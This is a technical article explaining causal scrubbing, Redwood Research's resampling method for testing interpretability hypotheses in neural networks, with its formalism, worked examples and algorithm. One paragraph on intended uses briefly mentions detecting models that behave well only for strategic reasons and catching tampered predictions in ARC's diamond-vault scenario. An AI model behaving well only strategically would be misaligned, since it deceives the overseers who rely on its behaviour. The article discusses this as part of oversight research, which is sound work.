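# Causal scrubbing and the testing of interpretability hypotheses by resampling

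## What causal scrubbing is for and where it came from

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces a given behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, published it in December 2022. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and internal values. Results in this field often explain a behaviour by assigning roles to parts of the network. For example, one group of components might detect that a name has occurred twice, while another copies the other name to the output. Such explanations are easy to believe but hard to evaluate. Causal scrubbing is an attempt to evaluate them without relying on the researcher's own sense of what is convincing. The tester works out which internal values would be interchangeable if the explanation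 were true, swaps them, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

### Networks as graphs

A neural network's calculation can be drawn as a computational graph, a diagram in which nodes are operations and edges carry one node's output to the next. A node's value on a given input is its activation, which is usually a list of numbers. The same network can be drawn as many different graphs. A researcher can give every neuron its own node or treat a whole layer as one node, as long as the network's outputs stay the same.

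The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a language model, the loss on one prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. From here on, "behaviour" means the measured quantity that someone wants to explain, usually the network's average loss on a chosen dataset.

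These networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Much of the work relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer converts each token into a vector, updates the vectors through a series of layers, and then turns them into a score for every possible next token. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

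Layers come in two kinds. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each position separately, through a bank of neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, after a normalisation that makes the weights sum to one, gives the weight $A_{ij}$ with which position $i$ draws on position $j$. The head then adds

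$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

to the stream at $i$, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. Queries and keys settle where information comes from; values settle what travels. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the heads in a layer are independent and additive. This is a great convenience for anyone testing an explanation, because it allows a researcher to write the stream as a sum with one term per head and to replace a single term while leaving the rest alone.

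### From deleting to swapping

The usual test of a claim about one of these parts is ablation. The experimenter runs the network, replaces the part's activation with something uninformative, and measures the loss. The loss should rise if the part has an important role in the explanation and stay about the same if it has none. Experimenters have used zeros, averages and values from other inputs as replacements, and the choice can change the result.

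Ablation is good at showing that a part of a model matters but much weaker at showing what information that part carries, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a pre-publication draft of the 2022 work.

Suppose a network takes whole numbers as input, and someone claims that one of its nodes detects whether the number is even and does nothing else. If zeroing the node raises the loss, that is weak evidence for the claim, since the loss might rise just as much if the node encoded the size of the number. A stronger test is to run the network on 6 but replace the node's activation with the one it has on 14. Both numbers are even, so if the claim is right, the network should perform just as well. If the loss rises over many such swaps, the node was carrying information besides evenness, and the network was using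 it. The claim does not imply that activations can be swapped between 6 and 7, since only one of them is even. But if a node is claimed to have no bearing on the task, it should be possible to replace its activation with the one from any other number without raising the loss.

Causal scrubbing applies this reasoning to a whole explanation. It makes the permitted swaps throughout the network in the same run, repeats this over many random draws, and averages the results.

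### How researchers checked explanations before December 2022

Earlier projects designed their tests by hand for each case. One project studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the score of B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, argued that these heads are a main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text. They gave six lines of argument and rated ablation, which means removing the heads, by far the strongest for the models it covered. Removing the induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, and in small models without MLP layers almost all of it seemed to come from those heads. They called the same evidence only suggestive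 for models with MLP layers.

A second project studied modular addition, in which sums wrap round to zero on reaching a fixed number. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted a first analysis in 2022, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the full account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their one-layer transformer, which added numbers modulo 113, turned each number into sines and cosines at five "key" frequencies and used trigonometric identities to add the corresponding angles. Few explanations of a network have evidence as good as theirs. Ablating the key frequencies cut performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of cosines of the form their explanation predicts, the test loss fell from $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \cdot 10^{-8}$.

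The third case came from Redwood itself. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. An example of the task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They treated the model as a computational graph, looked for a circuit (a subgraph responsible for the behaviour), and arrived at one with 26 heads. To test it, they set the activations of the heads outside the circuit to their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They then checked whether the circuit alone could do the task, whether it left out any heads that took part, and whether it included any that did not. The circuit did better than a naive alternative but failed the most demanding tests. They also found "backup" heads, which copy the name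 only when an experimenter has knocked out the heads that normally do so. A plain ablation can therefore make a component look less important than it was.

These studies are careful, but each test is specific to its own project. Nobody can run the frequency ablation on GPT-2, or compare "falls to chance" in one project with "fails the harder tests" in another to decide which explanation is better. The main post of the 2022 series, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, describes how a reader evaluating a finding therefore had to understand both the interpretation and the phenomenon in depth, and then make a judgement call.

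Researchers still work this way. A survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), found that most interpretability studies used ad hoc evaluations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of other heads chosen at random. Without induction heads, the two smaller models predicted at chance level, while the largest, with 3 billion parameters, stayed somewhat above it. The control did little or no damage. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) returns to modular addition and again tests frequencies by keeping or removing them, then comparing the effect with that of randomly drawn ones. Random controls guard against reading too much into an ablation, but they don't show what the components compute.

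Redwood Research wanted an equivalent of property-based testing in software. In that technique, a programmer writes down a property that a function should always have (sorting a list a second time should change nothing, for instance), and a tool generates many inputs in search of a violation. For interpretability, this would mean checking explanations automatically "instead of relying on grit and researcher judgment". The practical motive was scale, since a standard test would help with larger models, subtler behaviours and teams too big for everyone to know everyone else's project. It would also be practical to use during the research and not only at the end, so that a researcher could start with a vague explanation, make it more specific step by step, and check the score at each step.

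### The 2022 posts

The work has eight authors. Two of them had first-hand experience of the older style of checking, Lawrence Chan from the modular addition paper and Buck Shlegeris from the indirect object identification project, which the group credits as a strong inspiration. The other six are Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Ryan Greenblatt, Jenny Nitishinskaya, Ansh Radhakrishnan and Nate Thomas. Tao Lin wrote the software, and Kshitij Sachan contributed to early versions of the method.

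The work appeared as four posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety. The main post sets out the method, the reasons for it and its known weaknesses. A second post contains the appendices, including a mathematical restatement of the algorithm. The other two report applications, one to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and one to induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLP layers. Both applications required writing the explanation as a small graph and matching it to parts of the network, since the algorithm cannot work from an explanation in prose.

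### Explanations as defeasible arguments

Causal scrubbing takes its view of what an explanation is from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on formal explanations of neural network behaviour. ARC started from mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$. If nothing is known about how "$x$ is prime" relates to "$x+2$ is prime", the natural default is to treat them as independent, which gives an estimate of about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs up to $N$.

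This estimate for twin primes is sensible, but the same reasoning gives the same number of prime pairs $x$ and $x+1$, which is absurd because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections are milder and raise the estimate by about 30%. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning it supports its conclusion until someone points out a consideration that overturns it. A valid proof can't be overturned this way, but proofs are far harder to find.

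The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that proof is too strict a standard for neural networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a later ARC article, gives the example of an image-recognition network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into another neuron. To prove anything about the second neuron, we would have to rule out every other influence on it, including a possible "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the first. Interpretability researchers assume that there is no such neuron until someone finds one. ARC calls an account that rests on such default assumptions a heuristic explanation.

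Redwood Research adopted this frame and describes causal scrubbing as a form of defeasible reasoning. Taking two activations from separately drawn inputs removes any correlation between them, except what the explanation required the draws to preserve. One author later described the score as a measure of how good the model would be if it relied only on the input correlations that the explanation names. This is close to an experimental version of ARC's presumption of independence. A good score is therefore provisional. The authors say that a hypothesis can pass and still be wrong or incomplete, and they expect further arguments to overturn some that pass.

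The influence ran in both directions. In November 2022, Paul Christiano wrote in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation", and he named causal scrubbing as one plausible way to supply it.

### What the authors hoped to do with it

Redwood Research first intended causal scrubbing for checking explanations written by people. It imagined large interpretability projects in the run-up to the deployment of transformative AI, for which a standard, convenient test would be very valuable. (Shlegeris has since concluded that very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models are unattainable.) Because the score is calculated mechanically, a computer can also optimise it. Researchers could define a space of possible hypotheses and search it for the best one, or train models to write explanations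 that score well and make sense to people.

All of this assumes an explanation that a person can follow. The authors doubted that one would always exist, since the computation inside a powerful system might be irreducibly complex, and much of their interest lay in uses where nobody has to understand the explanation. The clearest case is the work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. On a set of trusted examples, the predicted images show the diamond in place because it really is in place. An algorithm would find an explanation of why the model predicts such images on those examples. When the model again predicts a picture of the diamond in a new situation, the algorithm would check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it does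 not, a thief may have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The explanation could be millions of terms long, since no one would need to read it.

The authors also hoped to catch models that behave well only for strategic reasons. One could take a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong one, search for explanations of why they act alike, and look for differences in the structure of those explanations that might reveal strategic behavior. Another possible use was relaxed adversarial training, in which developers train a model against failures too rare to turn up in random testing. This requires a mechanical way to judge arguments that a model's internals would lead it to behave badly, and they thought improved versions of causal scrubbing might provide one.

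## Writing an interpretation as a testable hypothesis

To make an explanation testable, the researcher chooses a number to explain and then states the explanation as two graphs with a map between them. Chan and colleagues found that this took some work on their own projects, but they valued having every claim in a common language.

### The quantity to explain

Take a set $X$ of possible inputs, a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs from $X$, and a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input. The behaviour is the average of $f$ over the dataset:

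$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x)]$$

To explain why a model $M$ has a low loss, the researcher puts the correct answer inside the input and the loss inside the function. Each item in the dataset is then a pair $x = (z, y)$, where $z$ is what the model receives and $y$ is the label, and

$$f(x) = \text{loss}(M(z), y).$$

Causal scrubbing represents the model and the measurement in a single graph, just as software for training networks builds one graph that ends in the loss. The measurement can also be something other than the loss. For example, the researchers who found curve-detecting neurons in Inception, an image-recognition network, were explaining a correlation between how strongly a neuron fires and whether a curve is close to a certain angle.

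The dataset matters as much as the function. Suppose every prompt has the form "...AB...A" and the expected next token is B. The average then measures exact copying, the best-known behaviour of induction heads. But these heads also seem to raise the score of tokens similar to B after tokens similar to A, and to predict more strongly when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage. An explanation has to cover these effects only if the dataset contains text in which they make a difference. Causal scrubbing therefore can't address the question "How do induction heads work?" until a dataset and a function have been specified.

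### The triple (G, I, c)

A hypothesis is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$, which Redwood Research defines as follows.

- $G$ is a computational graph that implements $f$. It must be extensionally equal to $f$, which means that $G(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$. The intermediate steps are up to the researcher.
- $I$ is the interpretation, a graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
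- $c$ is the correspondence, a function that takes each node of $I$ to a node of $G$.

The correspondence $c$ has to be an injective graph homomorphism. "Injective" means that $c$ maps different nodes of $I$ to different nodes of $G$. "Homomorphism" means that if $I$ has an edge from $u$ to $v$, then $G$ has an edge from $c(u)$ to $c(v)$. Each graph has one input node and one output node, and $c$ maps input to input and output to output. Both graphs accept the same inputs, so both can run on any item in the dataset.

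These conditions rule out some bad explanations before any test. For example, a hypothesis cannot have a head in layer 2 informing a head in layer 1, because $G$ has no such edge. A hypothesis that meets them picks out an exact copy of $I$ inside $G$, made up of paths from the input to the output. The nodes on this copy are called the important nodes.

$G$ may have nodes and edges with no counterpart in $I$ under $c$. Omitting them amounts to claiming that they carry no information relevant to the behaviour. In one early hypothesis about induction, $I$ has the same structure as $G$ except that it lacks the edge from layer 0 to the values of the induction heads. This hypothesis specifies which paths matter, but not what any component computes.

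Circuit studies often leave this kind of claim unstated. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It points out that Wang and colleagues tested for missing heads but never stated that their circuit for indirect object identification includes all the causal pathways. A hypothesis in the triple format can't leave this claim out, because causal scrubbing can swap whatever the correspondence omits.

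### A toy case

*Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the format with a small made-up network. Its input $x = (z_1, z_2, z_3, y)$ consists of three numbers and a true-or-false label, for example (5, 6, 7, True). Nodes A, B and C work on the numbers and feed into node D, and $f$ is the log loss of the network's prediction against $y$. The interpretation has three nodes of its own between input and output, each marked with a prime.

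| Node of $G$ | Node of $I$ | Hypothesis about the node of $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | A′ | Represents whether $z_1 > 3$; $z_2$ and $z_3$ are unimportant to it |
| B | B′ | Represents whether $z_2 > 3$; $z_1$ and $z_3$ are unimportant to it |
| C | none | Unimportant |
| D | D′ | Represents "A′ or B′"; C is unimportant to it |

The interpretation describes the network's method, which may be a poor one for the task. On the input (5, 0, 4, False), D′ is true because 5 exceeds 3, but the label is false. This disagreement doesn't count against the hypothesis, which implies that the network gets this input wrong. An explanation can therefore account for a network's mistakes as well as its successes.

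### What the correspondence leaves open

The correspondence pairs A′ with A but doesn't specify which activations of A mean "true" and which mean "false". Node A might output 1 for true and 0 for false, or −7 and 2, or a cluster of vectors for each value. The researcher's informal claim is that A *represents* A′, but causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim.

Node A′ sorts the inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that share a value:

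$$x \sim x' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad A'(x) = A'(x').$$

For example, (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) fall into the same class because both first numbers exceed 3. The testable claim is that A sorts inputs the same way, so that A's activations on any two members of a class are interchangeable.

Unimportant nodes fit the same scheme. A researcher can add a node to $I$ for each unmatched part of $G$ and give the new node the same value on every input. All inputs then belong to one class for that node, so the activation of that part of $G$ on any input can replace its activation on any other. With some regrouping of the unmatched nodes, the correspondence becomes a one-to-one match between complete graphs.

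Relabelling a node does not change the score, because the test uses only the classes. If A′ computed "$z_1 \le 3$" instead, the classes and the score would be the same. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a less obvious case with positive numbers, in which one interpretation is identical to the network and another stores $1/x$ at a node where the network stores $x$. Different positive numbers have different reciprocals, so both interpretations produce the same classes and get a perfect score.

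Redwood Research considered equivalence classes sufficient for a meaningful test of the hypotheses it cared about, but acknowledged that they cannot rule out every incorrect one. Relying on these classes loses little for a true-or-false feature, since anyone who knows which inputs a node separates can work out the labels by inspection. Continuous quantities are harder to test because the method swaps two inputs only if they agree exactly on a node's value. If nearly every input has its own value, hardly any swaps are possible and the hypothesis is barely tested.

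### Rewriting the network's graph

The nodes in the natural graph of a transformer, one per layer or head, rarely correspond to the features in an explanation. Causal scrubbing therefore lets the researcher replace $f$ with any function $f'$ such that $f'(x) = f(x)$ on every input, and explain $f'$ instead. The method's developers regularly used a few such rewrites.

**Splitting a sum.** The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so a node that holds it can become several nodes:

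$$r = a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + (\text{all other terms}).$$

The hypothesis about the parenthesis checker matches three attention heads to nodes of the interpretation and puts everything else into a single unimportant node. Each head's node also contains all the earlier computation needed to produce that head's output. The output of an attention layer can also be split into terms by position, so a hypothesis about induction can refer only to the term that comes from the previous token.

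**Duplicating a node.** A component's output may serve different purposes on different paths. If $u$ feeds into a later function twice, the researcher can write

$$g(u, u) = g(u_1, u_2), \quad \text{with } u_1 = u_2 = u,$$

and match $u_1$ and $u_2$ to different nodes of $I$. A head in the first layer might, for instance, supply one later head with its keys and another with its values.

**Merging nodes.** When two components compute one feature between them, the researcher can treat the pair as a single node:

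$$g(u_1, u_2) = g(w), \quad \text{with } w = (u_1, u_2).$$

If a feature's node in $I$ is matched to two components, both always take their activations from the same input. Duplicating the node and matching one copy to each component makes a stronger claim, because their activations are then drawn separately. Suppose one head outputs the feature plus some error and the other outputs the feature minus the same error, so that the errors cancel when the network adds the outputs. The errors still cancel when the two heads are swapped together, but not when they are swapped separately.

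**Projecting onto a subspace.** A claim may concern only some directions in an activation $a$. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, then

$$a = Pa + (a - Pa),$$

and the researcher matches $Pa$ to the feature and leaves the remainder unmatched.

**Predicting the activation.** Here the researcher proposes a formula $\varphi$ for a component's activation and splits the activation into the prediction and its error:

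$$a(x) = \varphi(x) + \big(a(x) - \varphi(x)\big).$$

The hypothesis treats only $\varphi(x)$ as important. If the formula is poor, the residual still contains information that the network uses, and replacing it with the residual from another input will raise the loss. Hypotheses about continuous quantities can be properly tested this way, because the residual can come from any input even when no two inputs share a value of $\varphi$. In the parenthesis checker, $\varphi$ maps the proportion of open parentheses to a vector.

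The work on induction used a different kind of formula. Three heads in the first layer attend to repeated occurrences of the current token. The hypothesis was that the only thing that matters is what each head would output if it attended only to the current position. A head's output at position $i$ is $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so $\varphi = W_O v_i$, and the residual is the difference between the two.

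Rewriting accounts for most of the range of hypotheses the format can express. Chan and colleagues report that, with some care, it let them run the experiments they intuitively wanted.

### Neurons that carry several features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, which is called polysemanticity. The hypothesis format requires an injective correspondence, which cannot match two features to one neuron. The solution is to rewrite the neuron first. The paper includes a worked example of the smallest possible case, with two variables and one neuron.

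Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to compute

$$y = \alpha x_1^2 + \beta x_2^2,$$

and the model has a single neuron that squares its input:

$$\hat{y} = (w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)^2 + e.$$

Training chooses $w_1$, $w_2$ and $e$ to minimise the average of $(y - \hat{y})^2$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are similar and both variables are usually zero, the best solution can have both weights different from zero, so that the neuron serves both variables. Expanding the square shows the price:

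$$\hat{y} = w_1^2 x_1^2 + w_2^2 x_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 x_1 x_2 + e.$$

The $x_1 x_2$ term is interference, which the task does not require. The hypothesis matches the two squared terms to two separate features and leaves the interference term unmatched, so the test takes that term's value from another input chosen at random.

Replacing the interference term with one from another input leaves the average loss unchanged. Because the variables are independent with mean 0, the original term is uncorrelated with the rest of the error and adds only its variance, $4 w_1^2 w_2^2$, to the average loss. The replacement has the same variance and is also uncorrelated with the rest, so it adds the same amount, although the errors occur on different examples.

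Although this interpretation labels part of the model "error" without explaining it further, the causal scrubbing paper defends it as correct, because the model represents both variables in one neuron and does not correct the resulting noise. The result also rules out a correction for this noise elsewhere in the network. If another part of the network corrected the output on exactly those inputs where interference occurs, drawing the interference from another input would leave the correction with nothing to correct. The loss would then rise until the researcher added the correction to the interpretation.

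Applying the same strategy to a real network means copying a layer's neurons once for each feature and adding an error term. The explanation becomes as large as a version of the network in which every neuron has a single meaning. The authors saw no way to avoid this. Someone also has to propose the decomposition into features, because causal scrubbing can test a decomposition but doesn't find one.

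The example also shows that rewriting the network's graph as an extensionally equal one can change the test result. The researcher could write the interference as two equal halves, $w_1 w_2 x_1 x_2 + w_1 w_2 x_1 x_2$. If the tester then computes the two halves on different inputs, the variance of their sum falls from $4 w_1^2 w_2^2$ to $2 w_1^2 w_2^2$, and the scrubbed model has a lower loss than the real one.

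### Specificity

One function can have a coarse or a detailed interpretation. In the toy case, a researcher could drop A′ and B′ and keep only D′, defined as "$z_1 > 3$ or $z_2 > 3$". Both versions of $I$ give the same answer on every input, but the three-node version is more specific. It implies that three separate activations each have a particular meaning, so it permits more swaps.

The additional swaps can expose an interpretation that is wrong about how the network computes its answer. Imagine a network that finds the larger of $z_1$ and $z_2$ and compares it with 3. Its answer always matches "$z_1 > 3$ or $z_2 > 3$", so the one-node interpretation fits it perfectly. The three-node interpretation requires an activation that depends on $z_1$ alone, and this network may not have one. A comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post on the failures of causal scrubbing, makes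 the same point about sorting algorithms. If the interpretation spreads quicksort over several nodes and the network uses merge sort, the interpretation will fail the test. Testing an interpretation with a single node for "the sorted list" could not distinguish the two algorithms.

*Causal Scrubbing: A Method for Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses* favors more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but leaves defining that preference for later. The score does not reward specificity, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* lists the inability to detect insufficiently specific hypotheses among the method's failures. A score is therefore of little use unless the reader also examines the hypothesis.

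### The objection from trivial rewrites

The vaguest hypotheses explain nothing. Under the rule for rewrites, a researcher can replace $f$ with a lookup table that lists its value on every input. If the model performs perfectly, its loss is 0 on every input, so a researcher can also replace $f$ with the constant function $f'(x) = 0$, which is extensionally equal to $f$ but doesn't describe the network at all. Both hypotheses pass with a perfect score. Chan and colleagues wrote that allowing rewrites seems innocuous but is "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". Researchers who prefer tests based on causal abstraction also dispute which rewrites to permit.

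"Causal Scrubbing: A Method for Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses" responds that the method is meant to check whether a given interpretation is faithful, not to generate interpretations or guarantee that what a researcher submits is a mechanistic interpretation at all. This is a good answer when a person writes the hypothesis, since nobody would present a lookup table as a discovery and any reader would notice. It is much less reassuring for automated searches, which the paper also describes as a hope, because nothing stops a program that looks only for the highest score from choosing the lookup table.

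They had no solution to this, though they suggested a budget for how far a hypothesis may restrict the random draws. This would penalise the lookup table, which allows no input to replace another, but not the constant function, which allows any input to replace any other.

Later definitions limit the size of an interpretation to exclude such cases. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires an interpretation to be a causal graph much smaller than the model's own. But if size means the number of nodes, a lookup table still qualifies, because the table fits inside one node. A useful limit would also have to cover the contents of the nodes.

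## Running the test: which activations are swapped and how

Given a hypothesis $(G, I, c)$, the tester makes as many of the permitted swaps as possible in each run of the network. If the hypothesis is accurate, the average of $f$ over many runs should stay close to its ordinary value.

### The two kinds of swap

In the toy case, the hypothesis is that A represents whether $z_1 > 3$, B whether $z_2 > 3$ and D whether either is true, while C is unimportant.

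For an important node, the tester may use the activation from any other input on which the matching node of $I$ has the same value. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True):

| Node of $I$ | Value on (5, 6, 7) | Value on (8, 0, 4) | Permitted swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | true | true | A's activation |
| B′ | true | false | none |
| D′ | true | true | D's activation |

While running the network on (5, 6, 7), the tester can therefore give A its activation from (8, 0, 4). The same swap at B would break the rule, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. But the tester can still swap D's whole activation, including whatever B contributed to it on (8, 0, 4). The hypothesis implies that D passes on only whether one of the numbers was large enough, which is true for both inputs.

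For an unimportant node, the tester may use the activation from any input in the dataset. C is unimportant to D, for example, so its activation on (8, 0, 4) can be used. A value can also be important on one path and unimportant on another. The number $z_1$ matters to A but not to B, and $z_2$ matters to B but not to A. If the network is running on (5, 6, 7) and every unimportant number comes from (8, 0, 4), then A receives (5, 0, 4), B receives (8, 6, 4) and C receives (8, 0, 4). The tester can also draw a different input for each of the three nodes and make all the replacements at once. The replacements come from other inputs, rather than being zeros, to preserve each activation's usual range of values.

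*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) applied both kinds of replacement to a real network, to test the hypothesis that 11 channels at one point in the network tracked the position of cheese in the maze. Replacing their activations with those from another maze that had cheese in the same place left the network's behaviour almost unchanged. Using activations from a maze that had cheese elsewhere changed it significantly. Causal scrubbing would make only the first replacement, since only that one should preserve behaviour if the hypothesis is true. The second is still useful, because channels that the network ignored would also pass the first test.

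### Giving each path its own input

In an ordinary run, A and B read the same $z_1$, so the tester cannot give them different values. Causal scrubbing solves this by treating the network as a treeified graph, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input.

A smaller example shows the construction. Suppose an input $x$ feeds into nodes P and Q, P also feeds into Q, and both feed into an output node R:

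$$f(x) = R\big(P(x),\; Q(P(x),\, x)\big).$$

There are three paths from $x$ to R: through P alone, through P and then Q, and through Q alone. The treeified graph has one input for each:

$$f_T(x_1, x_2, x_3) = R\big(P(x_1),\; Q(P(x_2),\, x_3)\big).$$

P now appears twice. When the three inputs are identical, $f_T$ gives the same result as $f$. To replace an activation, the tester changes every input upstream of it. For example, setting both $x_2$ and $x_3$ to another input $x'$ gives Q the activation it has on $x'$.

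The extra copy of P lets the tester check claims about single paths. If a hypothesis implies that P matters to Q but not directly to R, the tester can draw $x_1$ at random and leave $x_2$ unchanged. In the original graph, P has only one activation, so replacing it would also affect Q.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes causal scrubbing as resampling ablation on the treeified model, applied both to the circuit and to everything outside it. Other circuit tests usually replace only what is outside the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that in causal scrubbing the experimenter intervenes on every connection in the network.

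### The recursive algorithm

The program starts at the output and works backwards one path at a time, so it does not have to build the tree. In the steps below, a node's parents are the nodes that feed directly into it, and its reference is the input its replacement must agree with.

1. Draw an input at random from the dataset and make it the reference for the output node.
2. If the current node is the input node, return its reference. Otherwise, continue with its parents.
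3. Draw one more input at random. Run the network normally on it and take the activations of all the unimportant parents from this run.
4. For each important parent, draw an input that agrees with the current node's reference on the value of that parent's counterpart in $I$. Make it the parent's reference and go through steps 2 to 5 for the parent.
5. Compute the current node from the activations collected for its parents.
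6. The result at the output node is one sample of $f$. Repeat the whole procedure many times and average the samples.

In step 4, all inputs in the dataset that agree are equally likely to be drawn. The average in step 6 is called the scrubbed expectation, and the tester compares it with the ordinary average $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x)]$. When $f$ is a loss, the scrubbed expectation is called the scrubbed loss.

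In one possible run on the toy network, the graph has a separate node for each of the three numbers, so each can be important or unimportant independently of the others.

| Drawn for | Input | Condition on the draw | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (5, 6, 7, True) | none | the label, True |
| D | (8, 0, 4, True) | D′ true, as on (5, 6, 7) | nothing directly |
| A | (4, 1, 9, False) | A′ true, as on (8, 0, 4) | $z_1 = 4$ |
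| A's unimportant parents | (7, 2, 0, True) | none | $z_2 = 2$, $z_3 = 0$ |
| B | (2, 3, 6, False) | B′ false, as on (8, 0, 4) | $z_2 = 3$ |
| B's unimportant parents | (9, 5, 5, True) | none | $z_1 = 9$, $z_3 = 5$ |
| C | (1, 1, 8, False) | none | all three numbers |

Node A therefore runon (4, 2, 0), B on (9, 3, 5) and C on (1, 1, 8). Node D combines their activations, and the program scores the prediction against the label True. None of the three inputs has 5, 6 or 7 in its original position. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still predict as it would on (5, 6, 7), because one of the two conditions holds.

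B′ changed from true to false during the run, which is allowed because each draw only has to agree with the reference one step closer to the output. The draw for D had to keep D′ true, and (8, 0, 4) does so through its first number alone. The draws for A and B then had to match (8, 0, 4).

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. The pseudocode in the draft by Chan and colleagues checks for agreement on the current node instead of the parent, although the draft's text describes the step correctly. That code could draw (0, 5, 1) for A and (5, 0, 1) for B, since D′ is true on both. But A′ is false on the first and B′ is false on the second, so D would receive two "false" activations where the hypothesis requires at least one "true". A correct hypothesis would then get a poor score. The pseudocode in the published post is correct.

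Causal scrubbing makes all its swaps in the same run, rather than making one at a time and reporting a list of results, because its purpose is to get a single number for a whole explanation. One author later considered whether a simpler procedure would have sufficed, but saw no way to get that number without applying every intervention together. Errors accumulate as a result, since a node may receive several slightly wrong activations in the same run. The most detailed hypothesis that Redwood Research tested on its parenthesis checker combined up to 51 inputs in one run: four for each of two attention heads, 42 for a third head (one per position in the sequence) and one for everything else.

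### Drawing unimportant inputs together or separately

Step 3 uses one random input for all the unimportant parents of a node. Choosing the inputs differently would test a different hypothesis. Suppose R and S are unimportant parents of V, while X and Y are unimportant parents of Z. The tester could take all four activations from one random input, take R and S from one and X and Y from another, or take each from a separate input. Redwood Research regards all three as reasonable experiments and uses the second by default.

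The choice matters when unimportant activations are related to each other. If R and S carry errors that cancel each other, for example, only a shared draw preserves the cancellation. A hypothesis with separate draws therefore includes the additional claim that the network does not depend on any relationship between R and S. It is more specific, because it permits every swap that the shared draw permits and others besides. (Breaking a relationship can also lower the loss, which helps some false hypotheses to pass.)

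Taking the unimportant activations from one shared random input keeps the result from depending on how the researcher divides the model into nodes. An attention layer with 12 heads, for example, can be treated as one node or 12. If each node were sampled separately, the layer's activations would come from one random input in the first case and 12 in the second.

Redwood Research also gives a practical reason for the shared draw. The inputs to the treeified network should keep some of the correlations they have in the training data, though Redwood was not sure which ones matter. If a researcher started by sampling everything separately, the loss would probably be very high, and the researcher would immediately have to add claims about which activations belong together. The shared draw avoids this work in common cases.

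A researcher can change whether X and Y share an input by rewriting the graph. Merging them into one node, along with everything upstream of them, guarantees that they do. To have the program draw a separate input for each, the researcher can keep them as separate nodes and match each to its own constant node in $I$.

Descriptions of the algorithm differ in their default sampling. The formal version in *Causal Abstraction* draws a new input for each unimportant parent, and draws from all possible inputs instead of a dataset. Two implementations of causal scrubbing could therefore give different scores to the same triple $(G, I, c)$, so a published score should come with a description of the sampling.

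### What the draws preserve

Swapping activations destroys many of the correlations in the data. The appendix by Redwood Research contains two results that describe exactly which ones survive. Both assume a complete hypothesis, in which every unimportant node has a constant-valued counterpart in $I$, and both graphs are in treeified form. Each run then corresponds to a list of inputs $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one for each path. If $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution of these lists and $G_T$ is the treeified network, the scrubbed expectation is

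$$\mathbb{E}_{(x_1, \dots, x_n) \sim \tilde{\mathcal{D}}}\big[G_T(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big].$$

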